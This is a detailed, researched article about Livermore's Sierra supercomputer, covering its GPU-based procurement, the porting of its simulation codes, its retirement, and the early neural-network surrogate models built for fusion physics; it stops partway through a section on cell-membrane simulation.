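# The Sierra supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, its unclassified companion Lassen, and their use for machine learning

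## Why Livermore bought a computer built on graphics processors

Sierra was a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which looks after the United States' nuclear weapons together with the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories. IBM built it with graphics processors from NVIDIA and network equipment from Mellanox. It ran from 2018 until October 2025, and in November 2018 it ranked as the second-fastest computer in the world. For most of its time in service, it ran classified simulations of nuclear weapons so that the United States could maintain them without test explosions.

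Graphics processors provided more than 96 percent of Sierra's speed. Engineers also train neural networks on these chips, which is why Sierra appears in accounts of both artificial intelligence and weapons work. The purchasing documents largely show whether Livermore had neural networks in mind when it chose them.

### What the weapons program needed

The customer was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, and weapons designed to be replaced about every 25 years now had to last much longer. *With Sierra, NNSA Embraces Heterogeneous Supercomputing* (Feldman, 2018) explains that their components degrade and need replacing or refurbishing. The NNSA has to judge whether a weapon with old or substituted parts would still work without detonating one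 to find out. Stockpile stewardship is the official name for keeping the weapons safe and reliable without nuclear tests, largely through simulation and laboratory experiments. The NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program (ASC) pays for the simulation codes and the computers that run them.

The simulations are large because a weapon is a three-dimensional object in which plasma physics, fluid flow and the behavior of materials all matter at once. In 1995 the forerunner of ASC set a goal of running a basic 3D simulation of a complete weapon within ten years, on a computer capable of 100 trillion operations a second. Purple, a Livermore machine delivered in 2005, met that goal. Scientists regarded that speed as the minimum for reliable 3D work, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Purple supercomputer fades to black*. Designers still relied mainly on two-dimensional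 approximations until Sierra, because 3D runs took too long to be a routine tool, according to *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, a history by McCoy, Clouse and Neely, who ran the program at Livermore.

Every simulation includes some inputs that nobody knows exactly, and a single run, however detailed, does not show how much the result would change if those inputs were different. Analysts therefore run the same problem many times with varied inputs and study the spread of the results. They call this uncertainty quantification, and *The Clever Machinations Of Livermore’s Sierra Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2017) describes it as one of the missions for which Livermore wanted the machine. A study of a hundred runs needs a hundred times the computing of one.

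Sierra had 4,320 compute nodes, which are servers connected by a fast shared network. Each node had two IBM Power9 central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips found in any computer, and four NVIDIA V100 graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs were originally designed for drawing images and do thousands of simple calculations at once. Sierra's peak speed was about 125 petaflops, or 125 million billion arithmetic operations per second.

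### The CORAL purchase

Livermore bought Sierra together with two civilian laboratories, Oak Ridge and Argonne, in a joint purchase named CORAL after the three of them. By McCoy and colleagues' account, the idea came up over dinner in Washington. Rick Stevens of Argonne suggested to Michel McCoy, who ran ASC at Livermore, that their two laboratories formally buy as partners and bring in Oak Ridge. Livermore and Argonne had already worked with IBM on its Blue Gene computers. Stevens was prepared for a bad reaction, since Oak Ridge and Livermore had been quietly competing for first place in the world rankings. But McCoy thought one large order would get the attention of manufacturers whose main markets were elsewhere, and that Congress would like to see the laboratories cooperating. He asked only that Livermore issue the request for bids.

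Livermore asked for bids on January 6, 2014, and had them by February 18, according to the Department of Energy's *Collaboration of Oak Ridge, Argonne, and Livermore (CORAL)*. More than 100 experts from the three laboratories reviewed them. *Acquisition of the next generation Leadership Systems* (Coghlan and Bland, 2014) lists what the laboratories wanted, including a peak of at least 100 petaflops, 4 petabytes of memory, power use of at most 20 megawatts, and at least six days between failures that needed a person to step in. The laboratories ranked projected speed on a set of test programs above all of these. They wanted a fourfold gain over existing machines on programs that fill the whole computer, and a sixfold gain on programs that run as many smaller jobs side by side, as uncertainty studies do. Oak Ridge and Argonne had to choose different designs in case one failed, but Livermore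 could choose either.

Bidders were offering chips that did not yet exist, for delivery three or more years later, and the contracts allowed for this. Most of the specification consisted of targets that both sides reasonably believed the vendor could reach, and these became binding only after a later "go/no-go" review. Bronis de Supinski, chief technology officer of Livermore's computing division, told Morgan that the arrangement let Livermore accept a more aggressive offer, because it could revise what it would receive and could refuse if the vendor's revisions went too far. Separate engineering contracts paid the vendors for development work, including the time of IBM and NVIDIA staff who helped Livermore's programmers prepare their codes.

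On November 14, 2014, Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz announced that IBM would build both Sierra and Oak Ridge's machine, Summit. Argonne later chose Intel. The department gave a combined price of $325 million for the two IBM systems. The $425 million in the headline of R&D World's *Department of Energy Awards $425 Million in Next-gen Supercomputing Technologies* (2014) includes another $100 million for FastForward 2, a separate research program. Morgan estimates Sierra's share at $125 million and Summit's at $200 million. This outside estimate is rough because it assumes that a petaflop cost the same in both machines, which had different amounts of memory and different networks.

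### From "never" to a GPU machine

In the same 2017 interview, de Supinski said that four years earlier everybody from Livermore, himself included, "was saying that we would never go with a GPU-based system". That would have been in 2013, only months before the request for bids. He explained the reversal by saying that Livermore had looked at what was available and decided that the IBM machine was the best value for ASC.

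McCoy and colleagues explain that supercomputers had for decades become faster through higher clock speeds and more CPUs, but that this approach was reaching its limits by 2014. Livermore expected another CPU machine to bring only modest gains over Sequoia, its 20-petaflop Blue Gene system. Electricity was a large part of the problem. Purple drew roughly 4 megawatts for 100 trillion operations a second, and at that rate a machine as fast as Sierra would have needed about 5,000 megawatts. Sierra needed about 11. Blue Gene had saved power by using many small, slow processors, but Livermore had concluded that this approach was wrong for its largest problems, and it was wary of Intel's Xeon Phi chips for the same reason. IBM's combination of CPUs and GPUs offered a potential gain of tenfold or more.

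The same history calls the choice "a major gamble", because Livermore had not yet successfully run any of its large weapons-type programs, which combine many kinds of physics, on GPUs. Even the demanding test programs in the bid were poor stand-ins for them. Los Alamos had built a machine with accelerator chips, Roadrunner, in 2008, but the code written for it never made it into that laboratory's working programs. Livermore used its own GPU clusters mostly to visualize results. De Supinski's "everybody" is probably a little strong, though, because GPUs did have enthusiasts. On a cluster that Livermore installed in 2011, the physicist Rob Rieben raced CPU and GPU versions of an experimental fluid-dynamics program for a colleague who ran weapons codes. The GPU version pulled well ahead, and the colleague wanted some GPUs.

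Leininger (2015), a Livermore manager speaking four months after the award, included "low risk solution" in his list of the IBM bid's merits. The description was understandable, since the first merit he listed was that existing codes would run unmodified on the Power processors, so the weapons program would at least have a computer it could use. But those processors supplied only about 4.7 of Sierra's 125 petaflops. Had the codes stayed on them, they would have had access to less than a quarter of the peak speed of the machine Sierra was replacing. The hardware and its delivery were low risk, but Livermore was gambling that programmers could adapt the codes to the graphics processors.

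The most obvious alternative on offer, Intel's Xeon Phi, would have served Livermore badly, though nobody there could have counted on that in 2014. Argonne's Intel system, based on the next generation of Xeon Phi, was due in 2018. By October 2017 its delivery had slipped to 2021 with a different and still undisclosed design, and Intel abandoned the Xeon Phi line.

### What the March 2017 review settled

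Because so much depended on the codes, Livermore had left open how many GPUs to pair with each CPU, the most important number in the design. IBM offered two or three. Oak Ridge, which already had a large GPU machine and was confident that its users could exploit more GPUs, took three. Livermore's contract let it wait until a go/no-go decision in March 2017, when it could see how far its programmers had got, to fix the layout of the node and therefore the number of nodes its money would buy.

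By then de Supinski was happy with their progress, and several leaders of Livermore's physics codes argued for three GPUs per CPU, but the laboratory still chose two. A node with fewer GPUs cost less, so the same budget bought more nodes, and a GPU is wasted if the rest of the node cannot supply it with data fast enough. Later measurements give this some support. *The Design, Deployment, and Evaluation of the CORAL Pre-Exascale Systems*, a paper on Summit and Sierra, reports that programs whose data fit in the GPUs' own fast memory benefit most and may run better with more GPUs, while for some others the speed of the link between CPU and GPU matters more than the number of GPUs. McCoy and colleagues, looking back, call two per CPU a "sweet spot" for the machine's communications.

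Memory prices forced the next compromise. They began to climb steeply around the turn of 2017, because phone makers wanted more memory and would pay more for it than server makers usually did. The memory cost more than twice what Livermore had originally projected, a risk that IBM and the laboratory shared under the contract. Oak Ridge found extra money and kept 512 gigabytes in each node, but Livermore could not. Leaving some memory slots empty would have cut the rate at which data reached the processors, so Livermore asked IBM to fill every slot with chips of half the capacity. This gave each node 256 gigabytes without reducing that rate. Counting the GPUs' own memory, Sierra had about 1.3 petabytes, a third of the target in the 2014 request.

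Livermore also saved money on the network. The nodes connected to switches in their own racks, which connected to larger switches higher up, in an arrangement called a fat tree. Livermore kept the full connection from each node to its rack but halved the number of larger switches, which halved the capacity between racks. De Supinski put the loss at around 1 percent of performance across all jobs. The saving more than covered the rise in memory prices and left enough for about 5 percent more nodes, or some 200 of the final 4,320. This was a good trade for a laboratory that often ran many medium-sized jobs at once, though it would have been a worse one for a center whose users needed the whole machine for single problems.

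### Whether deep learning was a motive

None of the reasons Livermore's own people gave, as described so far, involves neural networks. But people can be selective when they explain their motives, and the test programs in the request for bids are better evidence. Vendors design and tune their offers to do well on such tests, so the tests show what the buyer was prepared to pay for.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *What is CORAL?* lists all thirty-three programs in the 2014 set, none of which involved deep learning. The eight with speed targets were physics and climate codes and the mathematical routines they use, covering quantum simulations of materials, cosmology, fluid flow, the atmosphere, and the transport of radiation and particles. A "data-centric" category, meant to represent newer kinds of work, consisted of searching a very large graph, sorting integers, a hashing test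 and a standard measure of integer arithmetic. Training a neural network is a quite different load, mostly multiplying matrices of fractional numbers. Bidders had to report their results on the main data-centric tests, but Leininger's summary of the requirements gives no speed-up that they had to reach.

In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's announcement of the contract, *Lawrence Livermore signs contract with IBM* (2014), Charlie Verdon, then head of the laboratory's weapons program, said Sierra would be dedicated to high-resolution weapons science and uncertainty quantification. The announcement does not mention machine learning.

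Four years later, in April 2018, the same three laboratories opened bidding for their next computers. Through this purchase, called CORAL-2, Livermore got El Capitan, Sierra's successor. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Rick Perry Announces $1.8 Billion Initiative for New Supercomputers* named artificial intelligence and machine learning among the intended uses. Schmidt, Yin and colleagues (2018) wrote a set of data-analysis tests for the purchase, one of about 24 sets that vendors had to run. Their paper, *Defining Big Data Analytics Benchmarks for Next Generation Supercomputers*, calls the set "a new addition". They left out deep learning because it had its own category. Training slides from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2018) show that this category contained CANDLE, a deep-learning project for cancer research; ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network;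 and two general types of network, convolutional and recurrent.

So the laboratories began to test for deep learning between the two purchases, after Livermore had chosen Sierra's GPUs. The lack of a deep learning benchmark in the first round shows that the laboratory gave bidders no credit for running neural networks well, though it doesn't prove that nobody at Livermore had thought about them in 2014. Even in the second round, the performance thresholds for El Capitan that McCoy and colleagues reproduce from documents for headquarters cover simulation speed, memory, reliability and power, but not machine learning.

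### Service, retirement and destruction

IBM was still installing Sierra in November 2017, as insideHPC's *IBM Readies Power9 Coral Supercomputers at SC17* (2017) reported from that month's supercomputing conference. Engineers first booted the machine around March 2018. It entered the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, in third place that June and rose to second in November, behind Summit. (Feldman's article, which appeared on the TOP500's own site, puts the third place in November 2017, before there was a working machine to rank.)

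For the rest of 2018, researchers used Sierra for unclassified simulations in astrophysics, climate and precision medicine while staff looked for faulty components, according to The Verge's *America’s nuclear arsenal relies on this brand-new supercomputer* (2018). Running real programs is a good way to find bad parts, and outside scientists can use a new machine only before it holds classified data. In early 2019 Livermore moved Sierra to its classified network, where it stayed for the rest of its working life.

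By October 14, 2025, Sierra had been retired, along with its unclassified companion Lassen and a smaller related system, and Livermore's users had until November 3 to move their files (Gonsiorowski, 2025, *LC User Meeting*). Sierra still worked and ranked 23rd in the world. SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating* lists the reasons for switching it off, drawing on WIRED's interview with Rob Neely, the laboratory's head of weapons computing. IBM and NVIDIA no longer made Sierra's chips, so spare parts would run out. IBM had also stopped supporting the version of the operating system it used. Large computers tend to fail more often as they age, and Neely thought Sierra was approaching that stage. El Capitan, also at Livermore, was about 19 times faster and used roughly three times the electricity, so Sierra needed much more electricity to do the same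 calculation.

Livermore could not sell the machine or pass it on, because it had held classified weapons data. Staff removed the lithium-ion batteries by hand, had the circuit boards and processors shredded, and had the flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, ground to powder.

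## The hardware, and rewriting the simulation codes for it

Livermore had bet that its programmers could move the weapons codes onto graphics processors. Much of the difficulty came from each node having two kinds of processor and two separate memories.

### Inside a node

Each half of a node held one Power9 CPU and two V100 GPUs. A Power9 had 22 cores, each of which worked quickly through its own instructions. Users' programs could run on 20 of them. A V100 had 5,120 much simpler cores and was slow when a program had only a few things to do at a time.

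The two CPUs had 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory between them, and each GPU had 16 gigabytes in the same package as the chip. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's tutorial for Sierra users gives a peak rate of 170 gigabytes a second for the memory attached to each CPU and 900 for the memory of each GPU. Over the whole node, the GPUs therefore had a quarter as much memory as the CPUs, but it was more than ten times as fast.

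NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between chips, carried data between the CPU's memory and the GPU's. *An Evaluation of the CORAL Interconnects* (Zimmer, Atchley and colleagues, 2019) put its speed at 75 gigabytes a second between a CPU and each of its GPUs. Filling a GPU's memory over this link took at least a fifth of a second, long enough for the GPU to read all of its own memory twelve times.

On Summit, three GPUs shared the connections that two shared on Sierra, so each Summit GPU got only 50 gigabytes a second. Zimmer and colleagues ran SW4, a program that simulates earthquakes, on 7,200 GPUs of each machine. The calculation itself took the same time on both, but Sierra finished in 493 seconds and Summit in 509, because data moved faster between Sierra's chips and out of its nodes. Sierra needed 1,800 nodes for this run, though, compared with 1,200 on Summit.

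With two memories, programmers had to decide where to put each large piece of data. A problem that fit in the GPUs' memory could stay there and run at full speed. For a larger one, they had to spread the data over more nodes or move it in and out over NVLink in pieces. Black, Bertsch and colleagues explain in *Sierra Center of Excellence* (2019) that the location of the data sometimes determined where the work ran. A step with little parallelism suits a CPU, but developers might still run it on the GPU because the data was already there.

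The system could also move data automatically. The CPU and GPU shared one set of addresses, and when a program accessed data in the other memory, the system fetched the block that contained it. This let teams move a code over gradually while still getting correct answers. But codes that relied on automatic transfers alone missed their performance goals, and most teams eventually wrote instructions to copy data explicitly. According to *Migrating to Heterogenous Computing* (Richards, 2021), SW4 was an exception because it reused its data so many times between transfers that the automatic method slowed the code very little.

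Each node also had a 1.6-terabyte flash drive for temporary files. *The Design, Deployment, and Evaluation of the CORAL Pre-Exascale Systems* reports that large jobs could write to these drives up to four times as fast as to the shared file system, though smaller jobs sometimes did better without them.

### Two peak speeds from the same chips

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sierra* lists 17,280 GPUs with a combined peak of 120.96 petaflops, or 7 teraflops (trillion operations a second) each. The CPUs supplied the rest of Sierra's 125.6-petaflop peak. These figures are for double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64-bit numbers with about 16 significant digits.

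The V100 also had tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices of 16-bit numbers, which have only about three significant digits. Neely (2019), in *Sierra*, gives NVIDIA's peak for them as 112 teraflops in the version of the chip for ordinary expansion slots and 125 in the NVLink version. For Sierra's 17,280 GPUs, that adds up to 1.94 to 2.16 exaflops, or about two billion billion operations a second. Sierra had the NVLink version, but Livermore's double-precision total uses the slot version's 7 teraflops instead of the NVLink version's 7.8. In either version, the tensor peak is 16 times the double-precision peak. Speaking at an NVIDIA conference, Neely credited Sierra with potential "exascale-level performance" for AI applications, which is correct if measured by peak tensor operations.

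The large matrices in neural-network training divide into the small blocks that tensor cores handle. Training also tolerates low-precision numbers, since each step makes a small, noisy correction and later steps can make up for its errors. In a physics simulation, each time step starts from the result of the last, so rounding errors can build up over tens of thousands of steps. Most of the work in a simulation also involves operations other than multiplying large matrices. A fluid-dynamics code, for example, typically updates each small cell of space from the values in neighboring cells.

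In the design paper on Summit and Sierra, deep-learning programs ran up to 79 times faster per node than on Titan, Oak Ridge's older GPU machine, while several data-analysis programs were at most 11 times faster. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tensor cores, because the analysis programs depended mainly on CPUs, memory and the network.

Both totals are peaks, reachable only if the arithmetic circuits are never idle. A V100 could read about 112 billion double-precision numbers a second from its own memory, so to sustain 7 teraflops it had to do about 62 operations on each number it read. Many loops in physics codes do only a few. Livermore's developers therefore looked for algorithms that do more arithmetic per number. For instance, some codes stopped storing a large matrix and instead recalculated its effect each time they needed it.

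Sierra reached 94.6 petaflops on Linpack, the test used to rank the world's supercomputers, or 75 percent of its double-precision peak, according to TOP500 (2023). Linpack solves a huge set of linear equations and reuses each number many times, so it suits GPUs much better than most simulations do.

### Preparing the codes

The weapons program's codes ran from hundreds of thousands to millions of lines, often in several languages, and teams of 10 to 20 or more people had worked on them for at least 15 years. Neely's example of a typical code had 900,000 lines and grew by about 60,000 a year. The teams had to continue their normal work while adapting the codes, which also had to keep running on laptops and ordinary clusters. Most of the codes would probably outlive Sierra. Separate versions for Sierra would have meant maintaining two versions of each code, and years of checks against experiments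 would have applied less directly to the new versions.

The IBM and NVIDIA specialists who helped the code teams worked through a Center of Excellence, which Livermore set up early in the contract. Some of them worked at the laboratory, and those with security clearances could see classified codes. The center planned six months at a time and scheduled more work than it could finish, so that people could switch to another task when one got stuck. Black and colleagues say that some of the worst inefficiencies came when a vendor's expert joined a team that was too busy with other work to offer guidance.

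Classification and export controls prevented most vendor staff from receiving copies of the weapons codes. Many teams therefore wrote mini-apps, small programs that contained the main calculations of a large code and little else. Teams with a public mini-app got help quickly, while others struggled to get support early on. However, a shortcut that worked in a mini-app might be impossible in the full program. Teams then moved to three smaller machines that Livermore had installed ahead of Sierra, with the previous generation of IBM and NVIDIA chips.

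Black and colleagues give the history of one large production code, measured against a node with only CPUs:

| Step | Speed relative to the CPU node |
|---|---|
| First run, on an older GPU machine | 0.01 |
| Move less data between the memories | 0.03 |
| Request new blocks of memory less often | 0.44 |
| Let the CPU continue without waiting for the GPU | 1.1 |
| Tune individual GPU routines | 1.9 |
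| Switch to an early-access machine | 5.3 |
| Switch to Sierra | 6.9 |

The code at first ran a hundred times slower on GPUs than on CPUs. Programmers made it 190 times faster on the same hardware, and newer chips then made it less than four times faster again. The biggest improvement came from requesting memory less often, because a request through NVIDIA's software could take 100 times as long as an ordinary one. Livermore wrote a library, Umpire, that requests one large block of memory at the start and hands out pieces of it as the program needs them.

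### Separating a loop from the way it runs

CUDA, NVIDIA's own system, was the obvious way to program its chips, but Livermore ruled it out almost immediately for the large codes because it would have tied them to one manufacturer and made them harder to maintain. Black and colleagues think that writing a special version for each machine can be worth the effort for a program with a few hundred or a few thousand lines of heavy calculation.

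The next candidate was OpenMP, a standard in which programmers add annotations that tell the compiler how to run a piece of code in parallel. In Morgan's 2017 interview, de Supinski still expected most of Livermore's applications to use it. But code that had to run on both CPUs and GPUs needed so many different annotations that developers found them overwhelming, and it still wasn't very portable.

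Most of the C++ teams settled on RAJA, a library that Livermore had developed itself. It separates what a loop calculates from how the computer carries it out. Here is an ordinary loop, simplified from an example in Richards's slides, that multiplies each number in one list by a constant and adds it to another list:

```cpp
for (int i = 0; i < n; ++i) {
  y[i] += a * x[i];
}
```

With RAJA it becomes:

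```cpp
RAJA::forall<exec_policy>(range, [=] (int i) {
  y[i] += a * x[i];
});
```

The line that does the calculation is the same. The `range` sets the values of `i`, and `exec_policy`, which the programmer defines elsewhere, sets how the loop runs. One policy goes through the values in order on a single CPU core, another divides them among several cores, and a third uses CUDA to run them on a GPU. To move to a different machine, programmers change the policy and can leave the thousands of loop bodies as they are. Teams could also convert one loop at a time.

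If thousands of GPU threads all add to one running total, they can overwrite each other's results, so RAJA provides special variables that combine the contributions safely. GPU code is hard to debug, and RAJA also made errors easier to find. A team could first run a new loop one iteration at a time on a CPU to check the answer, then on several CPU cores to expose conflicts between threads, and only then on the GPU.

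RAJA could not make a loop like this one reach peak speed. The loop does two arithmetic operations for every three numbers it moves to or from memory, so a V100's memory would limit it to about 75 billion operations a second, or 1 percent of the chip's peak. A Power9 would manage about 14 billion. The GPU would still run the loop more than five times as fast because its memory is faster.

### Fortran and the boundaries between GPUs

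RAJA depends on C++ features that Fortran, the language of many older scientific codes, doesn't have, so Fortran teams had to use OpenMP and compilers that were not ready. One team spent nearly two years working with compiler developers and reported more than 60 problems before it could compile its whole code for the GPUs. Features that Fortran shares with C worked after a short period of fixes, but more modern ones took much longer. Debugging tools did not fully support them, because IBM's compiler had to translate the Fortran into C before NVIDIA's software could process it. By 2021 Richards was advising people to write their Fortran as much like C as possible.

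Exchanging data between GPUs was another problem. A large simulation divides space into blocks, one for each GPU, and each block regularly needs the values at the edges of its neighbors, which can number 26 in three dimensions. Zimmer and colleagues timed this exchange in Ares, a fluid-dynamics code, on a problem with 192 million cells. Ares ran 13 times faster on 32 Sierra nodes than on 32 nodes of a CPU cluster, but communication took 30 percent of the running time, compared with 3.4 percent on the cluster.

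Communication was about one and a half times as fast on Sierra as on the cluster, while the rest of the program was about 18 times as fast. A run that took 100 minutes on the cluster, 3.4 of them spent communicating, would take 7.7 minutes on Sierra, with about 2.3 spent communicating.

Livermore wrote a mini-app, Comb, to measure how the time was spent. Only about half was spent sending messages. The rest was spent packing and unpacking, that is, collecting edge values from scattered places in memory before sending them and putting them back afterward. On a GPU, this required many tiny tasks, each of which took a fixed time to start, often longer than the work itself. The developers tried packing on the CPU and starting many GPU tasks together, among other remedies.

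Some methods remained a poor fit for GPUs, including Monte Carlo codes, which Richards still listed among the unfinished work in 2021. These codes follow many random particle histories, which soon take different paths through the program, but a GPU is fastest when groups of threads all carry out the same instruction.

### What a speedup means

Black and colleagues published results for five codes, giving Sierra's speedup over the same number of nodes with two Intel Broadwell CPUs each and no GPUs.

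| Code | Test problem | Programming method | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SW4 | Earthquake on the Hayward Fault | C++, RAJA | 28 |
| Ardra | Particle transport for reactor safety | C++, RAJA | 16 |
| Ares | Turbulent mixing of fluids | C++, RAJA | 13 |
| ALE3D | Shaped explosive charge | C++, RAJA | 8 |
| Kull/Teton | Radiation from a sphere | Fortran, OpenMP | 7 |

According to the same paper, speedup is an imperfect measure. A poorly tuned CPU version makes the GPU version look better, and comparing nodes ignores the difference in their cost. Speedup also depends on the problem's size, because a small problem leaves most of a GPU idle.

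Richards proposed throughput curves as a better way to compare machines. A team runs one problem on a single node at increasing sizes until the memory is full, and plots how many unknown quantities the node processes per second. The curve climbs at first because the extra work fills idle circuits. It then levels off at what Richards calls the saturation point, after which doubling the problem's size doubles the run time.

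Ardra's throughput curve shows how the speedup from GPUs depended on problem size. At saturation, a Sierra node was 27 times as fast as a CPU node, well above the 16 in the table. But the Sierra node needed about an eighth of its memory in use to reach full speed, while the CPU node needed only about 1/770. Spreading a problem over more nodes can give an answer sooner, but it leaves less work for each node. On Sierra this became inefficient after roughly an eightfold spread, while the CPU cluster could go much further. GPUs therefore helped most with very large problems and with many medium-sized ones at once, and were less useful for finishing one modest simulation as fast as possible. The curve still doesn't account for cost.

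### The Hayward Fault run

In the summer of 2018, Livermore researchers used SW4 to simulate a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the Hayward Fault, which runs along the east side of San Francisco Bay. They ran it on both Sierra and Cori, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory machine with Intel Xeon Phi processors. The simulation covered 90 seconds of shaking in a block of ground 120 kilometers long, 80 wide and 35 deep. It used 25.8 billion grid points and 63,063 time steps.

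Cori needed 8,192 nodes, 85 percent of the machine, and Sierra needed 256, or 6 percent. Both runs took 10.3 hours, so one Sierra node did the work of 32 Cori nodes. The two versions gave the same peak ground velocity to ten decimal places, which is good evidence that moving the code to GPUs had not changed the physics.

The comparison may favor Sierra a little, because the Cori run saved its state every 4,000 steps in case of a crash and the Sierra run did not. Even so, the Cori nodes had a combined peak of about 23 petaflops, compared with only about 7.4 for the Sierra nodes. Sierra evidently did more useful work per petaflop of peak speed, though the timings don't show how much of this came from the hardware and how much from better-tuned code.

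The output of the whole machine matters more to a laboratory with many earthquakes to simulate. Sierra had room for nearly 17 such runs at once, while Cori had room for only one, with 15 percent of its nodes unused. The ratio is about 14 to 1 if those unused nodes are counted. *Preparation and Optimization of a Diverse Workload for a Large-Scale Heterogeneous System* (Karlin, Park and colleagues, 2019) also reports a gain of up to 14 times over Cori for seismic work.

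The researchers used the extra capacity to simulate higher-frequency shaking. Their first runs went up to 5 cycles a second, and in August 2018 they reached 10, which covers most of the frequencies that matter to engineers. Doubling the frequency requires twice as many grid points in each of three directions and twice as many time steps, or 16 times the computing.

### What carried over to El Capitan

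El Capitan, Sierra's successor, has AMD GPUs, which do not run CUDA programs directly. Livermore's decision to keep CUDA out of its large codes therefore made them easier to move to the new machine. RAJA can also run loops through HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, so teams could keep their loop bodies and change the execution policy.

Livermore formed another Center of Excellence. Under Richards's 2021 plan, teams would first check that each code compiled and ran and that the debugging tools worked, then measure the code's speed and look for bottlenecks, and finally tune it at large scale without slowing it down on other machines.

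El Capitan's memory is simpler, however. Each of its AMD chips combines CPU and GPU cores that share one memory, so a program no longer has to copy data between separate CPU and GPU memories or fit its most frequently used data into the smaller one. Much of the copying code that teams wrote for Sierra is unnecessary on El Capitan. The loops they reorganized to expose more parallel work are still useful, and programs still have to pack boundary data and send it between nodes.

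## Combining neural networks with physics simulations

In March 2019, soon after Sierra moved to classified work, Neely described how Livermore hoped to combine machine learning with its simulation codes, an approach the laboratory called cognitive simulation. A simulation turns a small amount of data into a huge amount, which a neural network needs for training. The trained network can then pick out the few results that matter for a decision, or take over part of the calculation. A network that predicts a simulation's results with a fraction of the computation is called a surrogate model.

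Neely divided the work into learning in the simulation loop, learning on the loop and steering the loop. The loop is the cycle that advances the physics one small time step at a time. *Neural Networks for NLTE* (Kluth, Humbird and colleagues, 2020) sorts the methods by how often a code uses the network. In the loop, the network runs at every time step and replaces some of the physics. On the loop, it runs about every thousand steps and can correct the simulation. Around the loop, which roughly matches Neely's steering, it runs once per simulation and can help choose the next one. The labels were loose, since Neely put molecular simulations that switch resolution in the loop, although the main example on Sierra made its choices between simulations.

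### A network in place of atomic physics

At the National Ignition Facility (NIF), Livermore's fusion laser, 192 beams heat the inside of a hohlraum, a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The hot cylinder gives off X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel. To simulate this, Livermore's HYDRA code needs values for how strongly the material absorbs radiation at each frequency (its opacity) and how strongly it emits radiation.

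Both depend on how many atoms are in each possible energy state. If matter and radiation are in balance, the code can calculate this from temperature and density alone. In a hohlraum they often aren't, a condition called non-local thermodynamic equilibrium (NLTE). The code then has to calculate the rates at which atoms move between states and solve a set of equations, one for each state. The krypton model that Kluth and colleagues used had 1,808 states and 98,531 transitions, and HYDRA ran it many times during a simulation.

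Their replacement took 42 inputs: the density, the temperature and the strength of the radiation in each of 40 frequency bands. It returned 80 outputs, the absorption and emission in each band. To make the problem smaller, the team used autoencoders, networks that compress data to a few numbers and rebuild the original from them. The autoencoders reduced the 40 radiation values to two numbers and each output spectrum to four, and another network learned to predict the compressed spectra from the compressed radiation values.

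For training data, the team ran HYDRA with ten different laser pulses and passed the resulting conditions to CRETIN, the full atomic-physics code. They tested the network on an eleventh pulse, where average errors were 7 to 10 percent and the worst was 54 percent. Average errors had been below 0.25 percent on a simpler problem with four inputs, so the team suspected that the training data covered too few of the radiation patterns found in real simulations. They raised the number of patterns from about 10,000 to 78,000 and trained a new network only for temperatures above 300 electronvolts, or about 3.5 million degrees. Average errors fell to between 1 and 3.3 percent, and the worst to 13 percent. When the new network ran inside HYDRA, the temperatures that the team compared were within 1 percent of those from the full calculation.

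The network cut the time for the test problem from 434 seconds to 65 on one CPU thread. The journal paper, *Deep learning for NLTE spectral opacities* (Kluth, Humbird and colleagues, 2020), reports a tenfold speedup for the atomic physics alone, which normally takes several tens of percent of a fusion simulation's running time. If it takes 40 percent, a tenfold speedup shortens the whole run by only about a third. *Neural Network Surrogate Models for Absorptivity and Emissivity Spectra of Multiple Elements* (Vander Wal, McClarren and Humbird, 2021) puts the share at up to 90 percent in some simulations, and a tenfold speedup there would make the whole run about five times faster.

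Besides speed, the networks were meant to bring more detailed atomic physics into simulations. The most detailed atomic models are too slow to run inside a simulation, but a network trained on their results takes little more time to run than one trained on a crude model. Vander Wal, McClarren and Humbird (2022), in *Transfer Learning as a Method to Reproduce High-Fidelity NLTE Opacities in Simulations*, first trained a network on krypton spectra that were quick to compute and then adjusted it with detailed ones. The network ran 19.4 times faster than the standard method, with an error of about 1 to 4 percent in the hohlraum's peak radiation temperature.

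These networks are reliable only in conditions their training data cover. *Developing a generalized NLTE spectral ML model for HED applications*, a 2024 conference talk, noted that most published networks covered small ranges of temperature and density, and presented an approach meant to suit nearly every experiment in the field. *Opacity predictions in plasmas under stellar conditions using deep learning* (Benredjem and Pain, 2026) reported close agreement with standard calculations for iron and nickel over most of the range studied, but still found large errors for hot nickel at frequencies with a very large number of transitions.

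### Predicting a tangled mesh

Neely's example of learning on the loop was a network that predicts and corrects mesh tangling. Many codes divide a material into small cells whose corners move with it. This keeps the boundary between two materials sharp, but swirling or shearing flow can distort a cell until one corner crosses the opposite side. The cell then has a negative volume, the equations no longer make sense, and the run usually stops. A user has to go back to an earlier point in the run, adjust the mesh by hand and try again.

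A network could learn from past failures which distorted cells are likely to tangle, and the code could then smooth that part of the mesh before they do. Smoothing the whole mesh blurs the boundaries that the moving mesh is meant to preserve, although it would be simpler. Neely expected a network to greatly reduce the time people spent tuning meshes, but he gave no measurements, so this was only a proposal in 2019. Livermore was also trying to reduce user intervention without machine learning, through new fluid-dynamics methods that Rob Rieben described in the same slides as "very robust".

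### Choosing which piece of a cell membrane to simulate

RAS proteins act as switches on the inner surface of a cell's membrane, and mutations that keep them switched on drive nearly a third of cancers. During Sierra's open-science period, a team from several national laboratories and IBM studied how lipids, the fatty molecules that make up the membrane, affect these proteins. Lipids rearrange themselves over micrometers and milliseconds, but a protein touches its neighbors over nanometers and microseconds. A simulation detailed enough to show these contacts could not cover enough membrane for long enough to show the lipids rearranging.

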